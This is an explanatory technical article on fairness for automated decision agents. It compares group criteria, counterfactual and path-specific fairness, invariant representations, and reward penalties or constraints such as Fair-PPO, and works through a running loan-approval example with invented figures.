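# Fairness through invariance: building agents whose decisions do not depend on protected attributes

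## How an agent decides, and two places to put fairness

Lenders, employers, universities and courts use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a university place or bail. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such decisions treat people unfairly and how to build fairer systems. Much of it concerns protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, gender or disability on which decisions about people should not improperly depend.

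A designer can try to make an agent fair in two ways. The first is to reward fair results, so that the agent scores worse when it treats people unfairly. The second is to build the agent so that its decisions do not depend on the protected attribute. This is called "fairness through invariance" because mathematicians call a quantity invariant when it stays the same while something else changes.

### The agent loop

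An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and affects what happens next. For an automated loan officer, the observation is the information in a loan application. The agent's policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to its actions, produces an approval or a refusal. The applicant later repays or defaults, and the lender's profit or loss becomes the agent's reward, the number it is trained to maximize over time. Then the next application comes in.

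Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the rewards their actions bring, usually writes the quantity to maximise as a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The later terms matter because actions have after-effects. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) describes a firm whose hiring changes its workforce and the pool of later applicants. Recruiting from unfamiliar backgrounds may lower the firm's productivity now but bring it better applicants in a few years.

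To choose well, an agent needs some prediction of what each action would bring about. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, describes an agent that looks at the situation, lists the possible actions, scores each one with a predictive model, and carries out one of the highest-scoring actions. The agent's world model is what it has learned about how its actions lead to results. Some reinforcement learners only estimate which action is best, without predicting a whole future state of the world. Holtman counts that as a world model too, because it encodes a prediction of how the world turns actions into reward.

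A designer can therefore impose fairness requirements in two places. The designer can edit the reward, which changes what the agent pursues, or edit the agent's inputs or world model, which changes what it can respond to.

Holtman illustrates the difference with a company whose agent serves customers through a website and maximises profit. Customers who feel mistreated may complain to a regulator, which may fine the company. An agent with an accurate world model will learn which customers tend to complain, and will give the correct but expensive service only to them. One remedy is to change the agent's reward by multiplying every fine by 100. This makes the agent much more reluctant to trigger fines, but arguably helps only if all mistreated customers are equally likely to complain. Holtman thinks a penalty based on a direct measure of bad treatment would be safer. The other remedy is to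 remove the regulator from the world model, so that the agent has no reason to single out the likely complainers. But the agent then has no reason to avoid fines either, and without some other incentive to treat customers well, it might withhold the expensive service from everybody.

The boundary between the two places is a little blurred. A company could leave fines out of its profit calculation. This would edit the reward function, yet Holtman reads the result as a profit maximiser with an incorrect model of how to make a profit.

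People already expect a business owner to treat male and female customers alike, even if the owner knows that one sex is more profitable. Holtman applies the central proposal to this case by restating the expectation as a demand on how the owner decides. The owner should still maximise profit, but use "a world model in which the distinction between genders is erased". An agent built this way keeps its ordinary goal but has no way to base its decisions on gender. It will earn less than an unrestricted agent wherever gender predicts profit. "Erased" has several conflicting technical meanings.

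### A lender with 200 applicants

A small example with invented figures makes the definitions easier to compare. A lending agent sees 100 applicants from each of two groups. The letter A stands for the protected attribute, which is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Y is the true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the agent's decision, which is 1 if it approves the applicant.

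In group A = 1, 60 of the 100 applicants would repay. In group A = 0, 40 would. These shares are the base rates: a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome being predicted is true, in symbols P(Y = 1 | A = a), where the bar means "given that". Income, in thousands, follows a simple rule:

Income = 30 + 10A + U

U is the part of a person's income that does not come from the group. It has the same distribution in both groups, so members of group A = 1 earn 10 more on average.

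### Protected attributes and proxies

The mathematics does not determine which attributes deserve protection. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes the list of protected attributes as given in each problem, as does most technical work.

Removing a listed attribute from the application form may not keep it from influencing the decision, because other permitted inputs, called proxies, can carry the same information. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that an address often predicts race fairly accurately, and that a person's choice of words may reveal gender. Lenders have long used addresses as proxies. In redlining, they denied or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of colour.

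In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) list redlining and a more modern case among the practices that a definition of fairness should rule out. In the modern case, they argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a gay man's Facebook profile almost surely does not hide his sexual orientation, because an informal study had found that the preferences of his male friends predict it. A proxy can affect decisions even if nobody knows it exists. Weak proxies can also be informative in combination. Months of browsing may reveal a great deal about a person's gender, even though one visit to one website reveals very little.

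In the lending example, income is a proxy for A. If the lender removes A from the form but keeps income, a high income is still evidence that the applicant belongs to group A = 1. Income may also be a good reason to expect repayment. Most proxies are like this, so a designer cannot just delete them all.

### Three group criteria

The best-known definitions of fairness compare statistics across groups. Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

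P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving 50 applicants from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. First, the lender could choose its 50 carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and the approval rates would still match. This can happen without malice, because an agent with little data about a group will choose badly there. Second, demographic parity prevents a lender from acting on perfect foresight when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose a lender knew exactly who would repay, and this led it to approve 60 applicants from one group and 40 from the other. To approve 50 from each, it would have to refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would default.

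Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead. Every group must have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers whom the agent approves) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom it approves):

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose that in both groups the agent approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In group A = 1 that makes 48 + 8 = 56 approvals, and in group A = 0 it makes 32 + 12 = 44. The approval rates differ only because the base rates do. A perfect predictor always passes this test, which was a large part of the test's appeal to Hardt and colleagues. The test is harder to check in practice, because a real lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

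Calibration by group concerns scores, not decisions. Suppose the agent gives each applicant a score S, its estimate of the chance of repayment. The score has this property if a given value means the same actual chance in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a

So among applicants with a score of 0.7, seven in ten repay, whichever group they come from. (Loftus and colleagues use a variant with the predicted outcome in place of the score.) This property is useful to anyone who has to act on the score, but it is a surprisingly weak protection. An agent could look only at the group, and give everyone in group A = 1 a score of 0.6 and everyone in group A = 0 a score of 0.4. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated by group, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would approve all of one group and none of the other.

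The criteria generally conflict when base rates differ. They are also limited because they all depend only on how often the values of A, Y and the decision or score occur together. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that differ in how the variables depend on one another, even where intuitions about fairness differ too. The recorded outcome can also be biased. Loftus and colleagues note that if the police are more ready to decide that members of a minority have broken their parole, a predictor can satisfy equalized odds or calibration against those records and still reproduce the bias.

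### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

To go further, a designer has to specify how the data are produced. A structural causal model does this with one equation for each observed variable, which gives the variable as a function of its causes and an unobserved individual part. The income rule above is one such equation. Read causally, it means that belonging to group A = 1 adds 10 to a person's income, which is a stronger claim than saying that members earn 10 more on average.

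This kind of model lets us answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. Kusner and colleagues describe the standard three-step calculation. For example, an applicant might belong to group A = 0 and have an income of 45.

1. Infer the individual part from what is known. Since 45 = 30 + 0 + U, this person's U is 15.
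2. Change the attribute. Set A to 1 and leave U alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. Income becomes 30 + 10 + 15 = 55.

Under the model, this applicant's form would have shown 55 had they belonged to the other group. A real applicant from group A = 1 who earns 45 is a different case, because that person's U is only 5, so the two share an income but differ in the individual part. Changing only the group letter on the form, with income left at 45, is different again. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates this with a 27-year-old loan applicant who has a 60% chance of approval. Swapping the gender entry is not enough to determine whether the chance would have been the same for a woman, because gender influences other entries as well.

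These answers depend on an assumption that data cannot check. Suppose U is distributed symmetrically around zero, and change the income rule to 30 + U in group A = 0 and 40 − U in group A = 1. Each group's incomes have exactly the same distribution as before, but the applicant with an income of 45 now has a counterfactual income of 40 − 15 = 25, where the original rule gave 55. No amount of income data could show which rule is right, and neither could an experiment that somehow assigned people to groups at random. Loftus and colleagues state the general result that models can give the same results for every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. The second rule is odd because it turns an individual's advantage in one group into a disadvantage in the other, and most people would reject it, but they would be relying on judgement rather than evidence.

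### From single predictions to agents

Dwork and colleagues proposed in "Fairness Through Awareness" that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, which became one of the field's founding ideas. Their definition uses a task-specific measure of the distance between people, which a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply. Any two people's outcomes may differ by no more than the distance between them. For example, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The "awareness" in the title refers to this measure, because working out who is similar to whom can require looking at group membership. Finding such a measure was the weak point, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge.

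In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) used data to learn a representation, which is the set of internal numbers into which a model turns its input before deciding. They trained it to keep as much information as possible about each person except membership of the protected group. They intended an impartial party to build the representation, and a lender or employer, who sees nothing else, to make whatever decisions suit its business. This anticipates in outline the second of Holtman's two remedies, which leaves profit-seeking intact and cuts down the information beforehand.

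Both papers deal with a single classification per person. Jabbari and colleagues opened the study of fairness in reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a series of decisions. Their rule forbids an agent to favour one action over another unless the favoured action has the higher long-term reward. The rule does not mention protected attributes, so a lender could obey it while preferring one group whenever that group is more profitable in the long run. Jabbari and colleagues regard it as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

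The move to agents still matters for protected groups. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, cite several results in which a fairness constraint, imposed on a single decision without regard to what follows, harmed the groups it was meant to help. This could happen in lending. If the agent approves more people from group A = 0 to even up the rates, and many of the extra borrowers default, their credit records get worse, and those records are part of what the agent observes when they next apply.

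## What it means for a decision to be invariant

To make a decision invariant to a protected attribute, a designer must choose what should stay the same and what may change along with the attribute. At least six versions of this choice are in use, and they differ even when applied to a single loan applicant. For example, under the lending example's income rule, Income = 30 + 10A + U, an applicant from group A = 0 with an income of 40 has an individual part U of 10. The same person would have had an income of 50 in group A = 1.

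### Unawareness and the flip test

Unawareness means leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs and changing nothing else. If X is the remaining inputs, the decision is Ŷ = f(X). This restricts what goes into the model and doesn't involve comparing people. A lender can achieve it without knowing which group any applicant belongs to.

The flip test changes only the stated attribute, with all other inputs fixed, and checks that the decision stays the same:

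f(x, a) = f(x, a′), for every x and every pair of values a and a′

When a form records a person's group in a single box, an unaware model, which does not receive that entry, passes the test automatically, while a model that does receive it passes only if changing the entry does not change the decision. Free text is harder to test because names and pronouns also indicate a person's gender, and the tester has to find them all. The same kind of test is useful outside fairness. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review in which changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not alter a model's estimate of the reviewer's opinion.

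Suppose the lender approves every applicant with an income of at least 45 and refuses the rest. It refuses the applicant with an income of 40, and would still refuse if the form listed the other group. Changing the group wouldn't change the decision for any other applicant either, so the cut-off passes the flip test.

A rule that passes the flip test can still favour one group on average. Suppose U takes every value between −25 and 25 equally often in both groups. Applicants in group A = 0 need a U of at least 15 to reach an income of 45, so 20 in 100 qualify. In group A = 1 a U of 5 is enough, so 40 in 100 qualify. The flip test cannot detect this difference because it holds income fixed, and group membership affects the decision through income.

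### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness lets income change too. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different, with everything the attribute causes changed accordingly. Kusner and colleagues write this as

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the decision after setting the attribute to a′ and recomputing everything that depends on it. Both sides of the formula condition on the same facts about the same person, so it compares two versions of one applicant rather than two real applicants.

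The cut-off of 45 is not invariant, because it refuses the applicant at 40 and would have approved the same person at 50. The decision would have been different for everyone whose U lies between 5 and 15, a fifth of all applicants.

Accounts of the definition often blur this distinction. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey, describes counterfactual fairness as making the same loan decision if the applicant's race or gender were different and all other attributes stayed the same. Read literally, this describes the flip test, which the cut-off would pass.

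The lender can fix its rule by averaging each applicant's actual and counterfactual incomes. For this applicant, the average of 40 and 50 is 45. The counterfactual twin, who belongs to group A = 1 and earns 50, has a counterfactual income of 40, so both have the same average and get the same decision. With the cut-off still at 45, the lender now approves everyone whose U is at least 10, which is 30 in 100 from each group.

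Averaging is only one way to do this. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, give the decision rule the set of a person's possible states, one for each value of the attribute. The applicant and the twin both have the set {40, 50}, so any rule that uses only the set must decide the same way for both.

The lender needs to know the applicant's group to apply the repaired rule. The average is Income + 5 − 10A, so the lender in effect applies a cut-off of 40 to group A = 0 and 50 to group A = 1. A person with an income of 45 would get a loan in group A = 0 but be refused one in group A = 1, so the rule fails the flip test even though it is counterfactually fair.

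Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let X be the preference for red cars, U aggressiveness and Y the accident rate, with X = αA + βU and Y = γU. An insurer that fits a linear prediction to X alone gets a multiple of αA + βU, which changes with race. An insurer that uses both X and A gets

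(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

and race cancels out. Leaving race out of the inputs is what makes the price depend on it.

All this requires a causal model. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. At the weakest level, the designer uses only inputs that the attribute does not affect, and needs to know little more than which inputs those are. At the next level, the designer postulates hidden causes and estimates them from the data. At the strongest level, the designer writes exact equations, like the income rule, and finds the individual part by subtraction.

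They tried this on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both inputs, so the weakest level left them no inputs to use. The typical error was 0.873 when the prediction used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 when it omitted only race and sex. It rose to 0.918 when the prediction used what remained of each student's scores after subtracting the estimated effects of race and sex, and to 0.929 when it used an estimated hidden "knowledge" variable. The loss of accuracy is modest, but they checked fairness by assuming that one of their own causal models was true.

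Kusner and colleagues reject the weaker requirement that changing the attribute have no effect on average. A randomised experiment could in principle check this requirement, but it would allow strong discrimination against half the population if the other half received equally strong favouritism.

### Counting only some of the influence

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the protected attribute, which can be too much. The usual example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s. In the data used in Chiappa and Gillam's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), the university admitted 45.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants, because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam do not consider it unfair for gender to affect admission through choice of department.

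Their path-specific version therefore changes the attribute only along the causal paths that someone has judged unfair. Suppose group A = 1 earns 10 more, 6 because of pay discrimination and 4 because of longer working hours. If the lender considers only the pay discrimination unfair, the applicant's relevant counterfactual income is 46. The cut-off of 45 still fails, but the lender can correct for this by subtracting only 6 from incomes in group A = 1.

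If every path counts as unfair, this definition is ordinary counterfactual fairness. If only the decision rule's direct use of A counts as unfair, all other inputs keep their actual values and the definition becomes the flip test. A lender who defends the flip test therefore implicitly treats every effect of group membership on income as acceptable.

To apply the method, a designer needs a causal graph with the unfair paths marked and a fitted model of what determines each affected variable. The model estimates the part of each variable that is specific to the person, then recomputes the variable without the unfair influence. Chiappa and Gillam tested this by altering the Berkeley data so that sex also affected admission directly. Predictions that used the direct effect were 71.6% accurate, and predictions from department alone were 67.9%. Their method reached 67.1%, so it had removed the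 direct effect and lost little other predictive information. They warn that when the equations fit badly, the estimated individual part absorbs some of the attribute's influence, and the correction will probably fail.

### Invariant representations

Other definitions apply to a model's representation of a person, written Z, and compare whole groups. Marginal invariance means that the representation has the same distribution in every group:

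p(z | A = 1) = p(z | A = 0), for every z

Class-conditional invariance means that it has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome:

p(z | Y = y, A = 1) = p(z | Y = y, A = 0), for every z and y

If Z is invariant to a protected attribute, so is any decision that depends only on Z. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that marginal invariance therefore implies demographic parity and class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds.

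When base rates differ, a useful representation Z cannot be invariant both overall and within each class. Suppose a share t of repayers and a share d of defaulters have values of Z in some range. Class-conditional invariance makes these shares the same in both groups. In group A = 1, 60% would repay, so 0.6t + 0.4d of the group falls in the range. In group A = 0, 40% would repay, so the share is 0.4t + 0.6d. Overall invariance requires these two shares to be equal, so t = d. Since this holds for every range, Z carries no information about repayment.

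The definitions also need very different evidence:

| Definition | What it compares | Level | What a designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Nothing; it restricts the inputs | Neither | A list of the inputs |
| Flip test | A record and a copy with only the stated attribute changed | Individual | Access to the model, and records that state the attribute |
| Marginal invariance | Representations across groups | Group | A for a sample of people |
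| Class-conditional invariance | Representations across groups, among people with the same outcome | Group | A and the true outcome for a sample |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person and the same person with the attribute and all its effects changed | Individual | A causal model |
| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | A person and the same person with only the unfair effects changed | Individual | A causal model, and a judgement about which paths are unfair |

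### Equal distributions can mean unequal treatment

A lender that selects by income cannot use one cut-off for everybody and approve equal shares of both groups, unless it approves nearly everyone or nearly no one. To approve 30 applicants from each group, it has to set the income cut-off at 40 for one group and 50 for the other. If it does not know which group each applicant belongs to, it has to guess from other inputs.

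Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that a fairness penalty can lead a neural network to encode the protected attribute more strongly. They trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities' faces to predict labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", and penalised differences between groups in how often the network gave the label. The networks never received the protected attribute as an input. They then measured how well a simple classifier could recover the attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of label and attribute, recovery tended to improve as the penalty grew. In one case, it reached 98% for gender.

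They then approximated the trained networks with a weighted sum of two scores, one for the label and one for gender. For each person, they replaced the gender score with a typical score from the other gender, a kind of flip test on inferred gender. In the networks closest to demographic parity, this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining a network from a different random starting point changed only about 7%. Because retrained networks also disagree, the test cannot prove that any particular person lost out because of gender, but that disagreement is too small to account for all the changed decisions.

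These networks had equal outputs and very unequal representations, so demographic parity does not imply marginal invariance. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the same result from methods that make the representation invariant, but such methods can move the unequal treatment to an earlier step. If a representation keeps applicants in order of income within each group and has the same distribution in both, it must give an income of 40 in group A = 0 the same value as an income of 50 in group A = 1. Class-conditional invariance has a similar problem. Parikh and colleagues describe a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Aligning the sick patients of both groups gives patients with different severities the same representation, which hides a difference a doctor would want to know about.

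Whether this is unfair depends on who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues' rule, that similar people should receive similar treatment, compares people as they are, so two applicants who both earn 45 are similar. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, would instead compare them in a fictitious world where protected attributes have no causal effects. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) draws the same contrast. In the fictitious world, the applicants who earn 40 and 50 are similar because the individual part of their income, U, is 10 for both, while the two who earn 45 have different values of U. This comparison is attractive if the income gap comes from discrimination, but a lender could reply that borrowers repay from their actual income.

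### Counterfactual invariance

Protected attributes are not the only things that should make no difference to a prediction. A model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review should probably not change its answer when "Adam Sandler" becomes "Hugh Grant", even if comedies and romances tend to get different ratings. Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance to cover all such cases. Let W be whatever should not matter, such as the film's genre, and let X(w) be the input as it would have been if W had been w. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to W if

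f(X(w)) = f(X(w′)), for all w and w′

with exceptions of probability zero. Counterfactual fairness is the case where W is a protected attribute. The two formulas look different, because Kusner and colleagues equate probabilities and Veitch and colleagues equate the predictions themselves. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove them equivalent for a predictor that is a fixed function of its inputs.

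Nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody observes both X(w) and X(w′) for the same case. But it implies a condition that can be tested on data, and Veitch and colleagues show that the condition depends on how the data arose. If the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, an invariant predictor must satisfy equalized odds. If the inputs cause the outcome, and W and the outcome are associated through a common cause and not through how the data were selected, it must satisfy demographic parity. In the lending example, the inputs cause the outcome and there is no selection, and the averaging rule approves 30 from each group, as demographic parity requires. A designer who trains for the wrong criterion may discard useful information without getting any closer to invariance.

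### Which definitions imply which

Unawareness implies passing the flip test when the attribute appears in only one place. Unless the attribute affects none of the inputs, neither property implies counterfactual fairness, as the cut-off of 45 shows. Counterfactual fairness does not imply passing the flip test either, as the averaging rule shows.

A rule can both pass the flip test and be counterfactually fair. One example is a lender that approves whole-number incomes ending in 7, though it would make terrible lending decisions. The group adds exactly 10 to income, so it never changes the last digit. Fawkes and Evans construct a similar case with odd and even numbers and show that such cases are rare. When all variables are discrete, in almost every causal model the only counterfactually invariant functions of the inputs are those that ignore every input the attribute affects. If the attribute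 affects every input, only constant decisions are counterfactually invariant. The averaging rule avoids this result because it also takes A as an input and relies on an exact equation for income.

Researchers disagree about how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. If so, the causal model would be unnecessary. Silva (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither implication holds in general.

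Counterfactual fairness does not imply parity when a permitted input differs between groups but the attribute did not cause the difference. If the lender's applicants from one group happen to be older, a rule based on age alone is counterfactually fair but still approves the groups at different rates. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest setting, where the attribute has no such noncausal associations and the decision uses only the individual part.

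The lending example shows why the converse fails. If income in group A = 1 instead follows the alternative rule, 40 − U, the distributions stay the same, and the averaging rule's formula, Income + 5 − 10A, still approves 30 in 100 from each group. But the applicant with a U of 10 would now have had an income of 30 in the other group, and a score of 25 instead of 45. The formula therefore satisfies demographic parity but is badly unfair to this applicant by the counterfactual standard. Silva's counterexample, which standardises scores within each group, works the same way.

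Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, seem to contradict this, because they prove exact equivalences. These hold when the attribute and the outcome are associated only because the data are distorted. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity if the records measure the outcome wrongly, for example because the police are more likely to report crimes by one group. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds if the outcome affects who enters the data, as when sick people are more likely to have laboratory tests. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration if the inputs affect who enters the data, as when a bank has data only on people who chose to be its customers.

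In these cases a designer can get a counterfactually fair prediction without structural equations by predicting once with A = 1 and once with A = 0, keeping the other inputs fixed, and averaging the two predictions weighted by group size. Anthis and Veitch tried this on census income data with a simulated protected attribute. When they simulated wrongly measured outcomes, the gap in demographic parity was almost exactly zero, while the gaps in equalized odds and calibration were 0.09 and 0.82. The method would not help the lender in the running example, because it averages over the group letter but not over incomes. An applicant's score would still depend on an income that group membership had raised or lowered.

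The equivalences also rest on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that happen to cancel exactly. This assumption is reasonable for nature but risky for a trained model, because penalising differences between groups encourages the model to make effects cancel, as the −10A term does in the lender's formula. Fawkes and Evans prove that without such assumptions, satisfying the statistical conditions puts no limit on how many people's decisions would have changed with their attribute. So where the causal structure implies parity, a parity test can rule out counterfactual fairness but cannot confirm it.

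## Fairness written into the reward

When a designer puts fairness into the agent's reward instead, the simplest method is to subtract a penalty for the gap between groups.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose the lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, and the agent predicts repayment perfectly. If the agent maximises only profit, it approves the 60 repayers in group A = 1 and the 40 in group A = 0, and earns 100. The two groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points.

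With 100 applicants in each group, changing one decision moves the gap by one percentage point. To narrow it, the agent can refuse an applicant from group A = 1 who would repay, giving up a profit of 1, or approve an applicant from group A = 0 who would default, taking a loss of 1. Either change lowers profit by 1, so closing the 20-point gap lowers it by 20.

Now the designer trains the agent to maximise

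profit − λ × gap

Here the gap is a fraction, so 20 points is 0.2, and the designer chooses the weight λ (lambda). Removing one point lowers profit by 1 and the penalty by λ/100, so it raises the agent's score only if λ exceeds 100. At λ = 90, the agent scores 100 − 18 = 82 if it keeps the gap and 80 if it closes it, so it keeps the gap. At λ = 110, keeping the gap scores 78, so the agent closes it.

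The agent therefore accepts the penalty whenever it is smaller than the reward the agent would lose by changing its decisions. Raising λ from 10 to 90 lowers the agent's score but does not change the decision for any applicant. The λ required also grows with the size of the loans, even if the fairness goal stays the same. If loans double in size, so that each earns or loses 2, the threshold rises to 200 and a λ of 110 is no longer enough.

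The jump from no effect to full effect happens because closing each point of the gap reduces the lender's return by the same amount. A real lender is unsure about many applicants and can close the first few points with little loss by changing borderline decisions, so its gap would shrink more gradually as λ rose.

The penalty also doesn't specify how the agent should close the gap. The agent gets the same score for refusing 20 repayers from group A = 1 as for approving 20 defaulters from group A = 0. Refusing the repayers is levelling down, which means making one group worse off without benefiting anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that levelling down is acceptable only under a strict form of egalitarianism that values equality for its own sake and ignores welfare.

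### Fair-PPO

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, added such a penalty to PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their version, Fair-PPO, maximises

L = L_clip − c₁L_value + c₂H − λL_fair

The first three terms are ordinary PPO. L_clip favours actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how far one update can move the policy. L_value is the error in the agent's predictions of future reward, and H measures how varied its actions are, which encourages exploration. The constants c₁ and c₂ set their weights. The new term is

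L_fair = α|Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + β|V̄₁(s) − V̄₀(s)|

In the α term, Ḡ₁ and Ḡ₀ are the two groups' average total rewards in the last episode. In the β term, V̄₁(s) and V̄₀(s) are the average future rewards that the agent predicts for the groups from the current state s. La Malfa and colleagues included both terms because past rewards alone are a poor guide in a random environment or early in training.

They also defined a counterfactual penalty, which compares each individual's reward with what it would be in a copy of the system where everyone's protected attribute is flipped. A simulator can run that copy, but a lender cannot observe what would have happened to its real applicants if their attributes had been different. Because the penalty compares only rewards, it does not require any particular decision to stay the same when the attributes are flipped.

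La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in two simulations, setting α and β each to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the first, agents grow and eat berries, and half of them can move only every second turn. Slowness stands in for the protected attribute. Several settings gave a smaller gap between fast and slow agents than plain PPO, though smaller gaps generally came with lower rewards. Agents under the fairest policies spent more time ripening bushes, which helps others, while those under the least fair spent more time eating. A rival algorithm, FEN, had the smallest gap of all, but its agents ate until the berries ran out, so average rewards were far lower.

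The second simulation is a hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three agents choose wards for patients, send escorts to those with impaired mobility, and move doctors to where queues are long. The penalty applies to the gap in reward between patients with and without impairments. The table compares Fair-PPO with PPO, FEN and SOTO, an algorithm that partly optimises a measure of social welfare.

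| Algorithm | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 |

The fairest setting reduced the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients. Another reduced it by 3% while treating almost as many patients, and a third left it slightly larger than it was with no penalty. Nobody could have predicted these results from the weights. The baseline is also weak, since plain PPO sent 56% of patients to the wrong ward. An impaired patient might well prefer SOTO's hospital, which has a larger gap but treats 240 people a day, to one that treats 69 with a smaller gap.

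### Constraints on the policy

A designer who knows how large a gap is tolerable, but not how much profit to give up for a smaller one, can impose a constraint instead. If the gap may be at most 5 points, the perfect lender gives up 15 in profit and earns 85. No fixed λ would reliably produce this result, because the agent keeps the full 20-point gap when λ is below 100 and eliminates it when λ is above 100.

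The usual way to train under a constraint still puts a weight on violations, but the designer sets the allowed gap and the algorithm adjusts the weight. The weight rises while the agent breaks the constraint and can fall again afterwards. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes this as turning fixed coefficients into multipliers that adapt during training.

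*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies constraints to an agent that decides about the same people repeatedly. The agent's reward resembles the lender's, with a gain for accepting a qualified person, a loss for accepting an unqualified one and nothing for a refusal. At every step, acceptance rates must be equal across groups, either for everyone or for qualified people only. The perfect lender already satisfies the second requirement because it approves everyone who will repay, so that constraint would not reduce its reward.

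The agent in this method starts without a model of how decisions change people's qualifications. It estimates these effects by counting what happened in earlier episodes, and it includes a margin of error that shrinks as data accumulate. It also has a separate policy for each group, so two people with identical records can get different decisions. Fairness in results often requires treating groups differently, as the earlier example of income cut-offs at 40 and 50 showed.

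Constraints multiply when protected attributes combine, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) develops algorithms for very large numbers of overlapping groups. Equal rates at every step also do not guarantee that either group prospers, a harder problem that Deng and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the well-being of the people it decides about.

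### Welfare functions

A welfare function addresses that mismatch by scoring how well off each group ends up. A common choice is the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the groups from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + …, with w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the benefit to the worst-off group, u₍₂₎ the benefit to the next, and so on. Equal weights would give a plain total. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the opposite extreme, which gives all the weight to the worst-off group. The agent then maximises the minimum benefit, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

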